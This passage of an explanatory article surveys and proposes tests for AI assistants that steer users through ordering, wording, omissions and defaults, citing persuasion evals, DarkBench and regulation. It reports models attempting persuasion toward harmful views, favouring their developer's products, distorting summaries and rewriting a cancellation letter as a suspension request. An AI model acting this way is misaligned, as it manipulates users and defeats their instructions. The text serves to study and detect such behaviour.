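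King says that Google DeepMind plans to study manipulation through images, audio, video and agentic capabilities, meaning a model's ability to carry out tasks for someone. Defaults matter most when a model is carrying out tasks. The team has also released its materials, so other researchers could add a more balanced control with little extra work. Each policy already has six cards in favour and six against, and a new group could read all twelve in random order.

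### Other tests of manipulation

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether models comply with requests to persuade people of harmful things. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval, introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless opinions to calls to join a terrorist group. The simulated user starts out disagreeing, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

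The test doesn't measure whether anyone's beliefs change. Kowal and colleagues argue that an attempt may fail on one person but work on another, and that experiments with real people on such topics would be unethical. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10% of cases on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so in about 90% of cases with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning.

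This test would miss an assistant that steers by framing, because it counts only content with an "apparent goal" of changing or reinforcing someone's views, and a well-hidden slant has no apparent goal. The test also asks models directly to persuade, which a cautious model can refuse to do. If someone asks an assistant to compare three heat pumps, the assistant has no reason to refuse, and it can slant the comparison by how it orders the list.

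*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Its 660 prompts are designed to bring out *dark patterns*, which are design tricks that push users towards things they don't want. Two of its six categories involve framing. One is "brand bias", where a chatbot favours its developer's own products, for instance when a user asks for a ranking of chatbots. The other is "sneaking", where a chatbot changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

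DarkBench tested 14 models and found brand bias in 29% of the relevant conversations and sneaking in 79%. Brand bias ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The 79% is not an everyday rate, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke sneaking. Alessa and colleagues studied news and review summaries using ordinary requests and a different measure, and found that about 22% of summaries changed the framing. The DarkBench models also date from 2024 or earlier.

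DarkBench might catch an assistant that leaves the main complaint out of a summary, because the judging model is given the original text. It is less suited to rankings, because it judges each answer separately. If an assistant lists its developer's product first, a single answer may not show whether the assistant is biased or the product is the best match for the request. The benchmark also has no human participants, so it can't show whether a slanted answer changes anyone's choice.

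An assistant can also change the task itself. In one 360-person experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), some people who needed a cancellation letter received one that asked for a suspension instead. Three quarters of them sent it, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. A test that checked only whether people finished the task would have counted every sent letter as a success.

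Yang proposes judging assistants by *faithful enactment*, or whether the completed action carries out the user's instruction. This test would catch a default or an altered form that defeats a clear request. It wouldn't help an undecided user who asks for advice.

### Company thresholds and European law

Some companies have rules about how manipulative a model may become before they must add safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change.

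This wording isn't limited to arguments, so an assistant that steered people through the order in which it presented information, or through what it left out, could in principle reach the threshold. But a slant that moved ten million people by one point each wouldn't substantially change anyone's beliefs, even if its total influence were large. The framework also lists the threshold under misuse, which it defines as bad actors using a model to cause harm. A slant that came from the developer's commercial interests, or by accident from training, doesn't fit that definition well.

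At least one other developer lists harmful manipulation among its four main risks, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft that covered "subliminal techniques" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the ban as adopted applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. They say the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

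Rules based on outcomes could cover a ranking or a default as easily as an argument. An assistant that hid the main alternative to a risky operation might well cause significant harm, while one that steered travellers to slightly more expensive hotels probably wouldn't, because each person would lose little. In either case, a regulator would struggle to prove the effect without a randomised comparison showing that the presentation changed people's choices.

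### A test that would detect steering by presentation

The experiments on rankings, summaries and defaults detected effects by giving people different versions of the same task. A manipulation test for assistants could do the same. Suppose researchers recruit people who live near a city that is planning a congestion charge and ask them to respond to the city's consultation. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of seven versions of the task.

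| Version | What people get |
|---|---|
| No assistant | The city's leaflet and a blank form |
| Neutral assistant | Six points for the charge and six against, in random order, then a blank form |
| Order | The same twelve points, with the favoured side's first |
| Wording | The same facts, with the favoured side's described more warmly |
| Omission | The same points, minus three that count against the favoured side |
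| Default | The neutral answer, then a form with the favoured response ticked |
| Open argument | A chatbot that says which side it is on and argues for it |

The last five versions are slanted towards the charge for half the people and against it for the other half, so news about the charge during the experiment would push equally with and against the slant. Comparing a slanted version with the neutral assistant measures the effect of the slant. Comparing the neutral assistant with the leaflet shows whether using an assistant changes people's views at all, which could happen even without an intended slant.

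The researchers would need to measure several outcomes separately:

- *Belief*: before and after the task, people estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely the charge is to cut traffic, and rate how much they support it.
- *Choice*: the researchers record the submitted form, then ask people to choose again on a blank form to see whether they would still pick the default.
- *Faithful enactment*: people say in their own words what they want the city to do, and the researchers check this against the submitted form.
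- *Awareness*: people say whether the assistant favoured a side and, if so, which. Everyone answers the second part, even if only with a guess.

The neutral group should also answer the awareness questions, because some people report bias on little more than a guess, as in the bookshop experiment. If 11% of the neutral group report a slant and 15% of the omission group do, the difference is only 4 percentage points, so the 15% shows much less awareness than it seems to.

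To study repeated use, researchers could randomly assign people to one session or to four on different days, each with new points but the same slant. Everyone would answer the final questions on the same date, a month after the last session, with no assistant and a blank form. That would show whether small shifts build up or fade, which the DeepMind evaluation can't show because it measured beliefs and actions immediately after a single conversation.

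### How many people the test needs

Ambient suggestion often has small effects, which take large samples to detect. The researchers might, for example, be looking for a slant that raises the favoured side's share of forms by 5 percentage points.

1. They assign everyone in the neutral group a side at random, on paper only. About 50% will choose that side by chance, whatever the city's residents think of the charge.
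2. The slanted version should raise this to 55%.
3. The number of people needed in each group is 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.
4. This comes to 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 people.

Seven groups of 1,560 make about 10,900 people, slightly more than Google DeepMind recruited. Comparing each of five slanted versions with the neutral one also raises the risk of a false positive. A strict correction for this would require about 2,300 people per group, or roughly 16,000 in total. Detecting an effect half as large, 2.5 points, which is close to the estimate for search placement in the bookshop, would require about four times as many people per group.

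Existing tests have had too few participants to detect some differences reliably. An earlier Google test, discussed in the 2026 follow-up by Kowal and colleagues, found no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulating people than its predecessor. The estimated odds of switching had more than doubled, but the margin of error was very wide. Kowal and colleagues think the newer model probably was more effective, though with so little data that is only a best guess. In the later policy experiments, about 520 people in each chatbot group could have switched sides. Reliably detecting the 3.5-point difference between those groups would take about 3,200 in each.

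A delayed follow-up needs even more people if it relies on the form. If the 5-point effect fades to 2 points after a month, each group needs about 9,800 people. Ratings on a 0 to 100 scale need far fewer, because researchers can adjust for each person's first answer. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and first and last answers correlate at 0.8, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 25² × (1 − 0.8²) ÷ 2², or about 880 people per group. If a quarter of the original 1,560 dropped out, the remaining 1,170 would still be enough.

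### Auditing answers across many users

The experiment would show how a slant can affect people, but not whether a real assistant has one. To find out, auditors could send the assistant many requests of the same kind and look for a pattern that no single user could see.

Suppose testers ask an assistant 1,000 times for the arguments about congestion charges, mentioning "for" and "against" in random order. An assistant with no preferred order would put the supporting side first about 500 times, and chance would usually keep the count between 469 and 531. A count of 600 would be strong evidence of a tendency to put support first. A user who asked ten times and saw support first in six answers would have learned almost nothing, because chance alone would produce six or more such answers over a third of the time.

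A consistent order may have a good reason, such as listing the cheapest product first. To check, auditors can describe two heat pumps to the assistant, one from company A and one from company B, then send the same descriptions with the company names swapped. If the assistant recommends the pump with A's name both times, the specifications can't explain the preference. A's reputation for reliability might, so auditors should also use invented names or state each pump's reliability.

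Manipulation tests should cover the product customers use as well as the underlying model. Kran and colleagues note that companies give their chatbots private instructions that outsiders can't systematically test. These would include a sponsor's instructions. Auditors would also need accounts with different histories, because an assistant that remembers its users might steer some of them and not others.

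To check for omissions, the auditors could list the main facts in advance and count how often each one appears. If the assistant mentions cleaner air in 95% of answers and shopkeepers' complaints in 30%, it may be slanted, or the complaints may matter less. Someone has to judge how important each fact is to tell which.

### The objection that no presentation is neutral

Every list has a first item, every summary leaves something out, and every form either has a preselected answer or makes people choose. A critic could argue that the "neutral assistant" is therefore another way of steering people, and that the test measures the difference between two arbitrary presentations. El-Sayed and colleagues agree that any conversation has to structure information somehow, but say that some structures are manipulative, such as those that exploit a bias to hide the most relevant facts.

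Randomising the order of a list solves most of the ordering problem. Each list still favours whatever comes first, but across many users neither side is favoured on average. For defaults, researchers can leave the form blank and require an answer. This also influences people, because it forces a decision on those who might have preferred not to make one. It is still a useful baseline, as in Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, because comparing it with each default shows how far that default moves choices.

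The effects of wording and omission are harder to test, because nobody can draw a summary at random from all possible summaries. Researchers can instead compare two slanted versions that mirror each other, one for the charge and one against. If people who see different versions make different choices, the presentation affected them, regardless of what a neutral summary would say. But the comparison can't show which version had the larger effect, or which choice people would have made with better information.

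If the evidence strongly favours one side, giving each side six points makes the other look better supported than it is. An assistant that gave vaccine sceptics half the space in every answer would mislead people in this way. For factual questions, researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to estimate things with known answers, such as how much traffic fell in cities that already charge drivers. A presentation that makes those estimates less accurate has misled people, whether or not it looked balanced.

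For the many choices that have no correct answer, the user's own judgment is a better standard. Researchers could explain why the assistant chose its order, wording or default and then let people choose again. A patient will probably keep her choice if she learns that the assistant listed a treatment first because it was the safest, but she may change it if she learns that the manufacturer paid for the placement. This test can also separate helpful guidance from manipulation, since both may change choices by the same amount.

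The method works only if people believe the explanation and care enough to reconsider, and many people in the bookshop experiment may not have. Researchers would therefore learn more from decisions that matter to people, such as choosing a pension fund, but research ethics rules limit how far they can let a slanted assistant mislead someone making such a decision.
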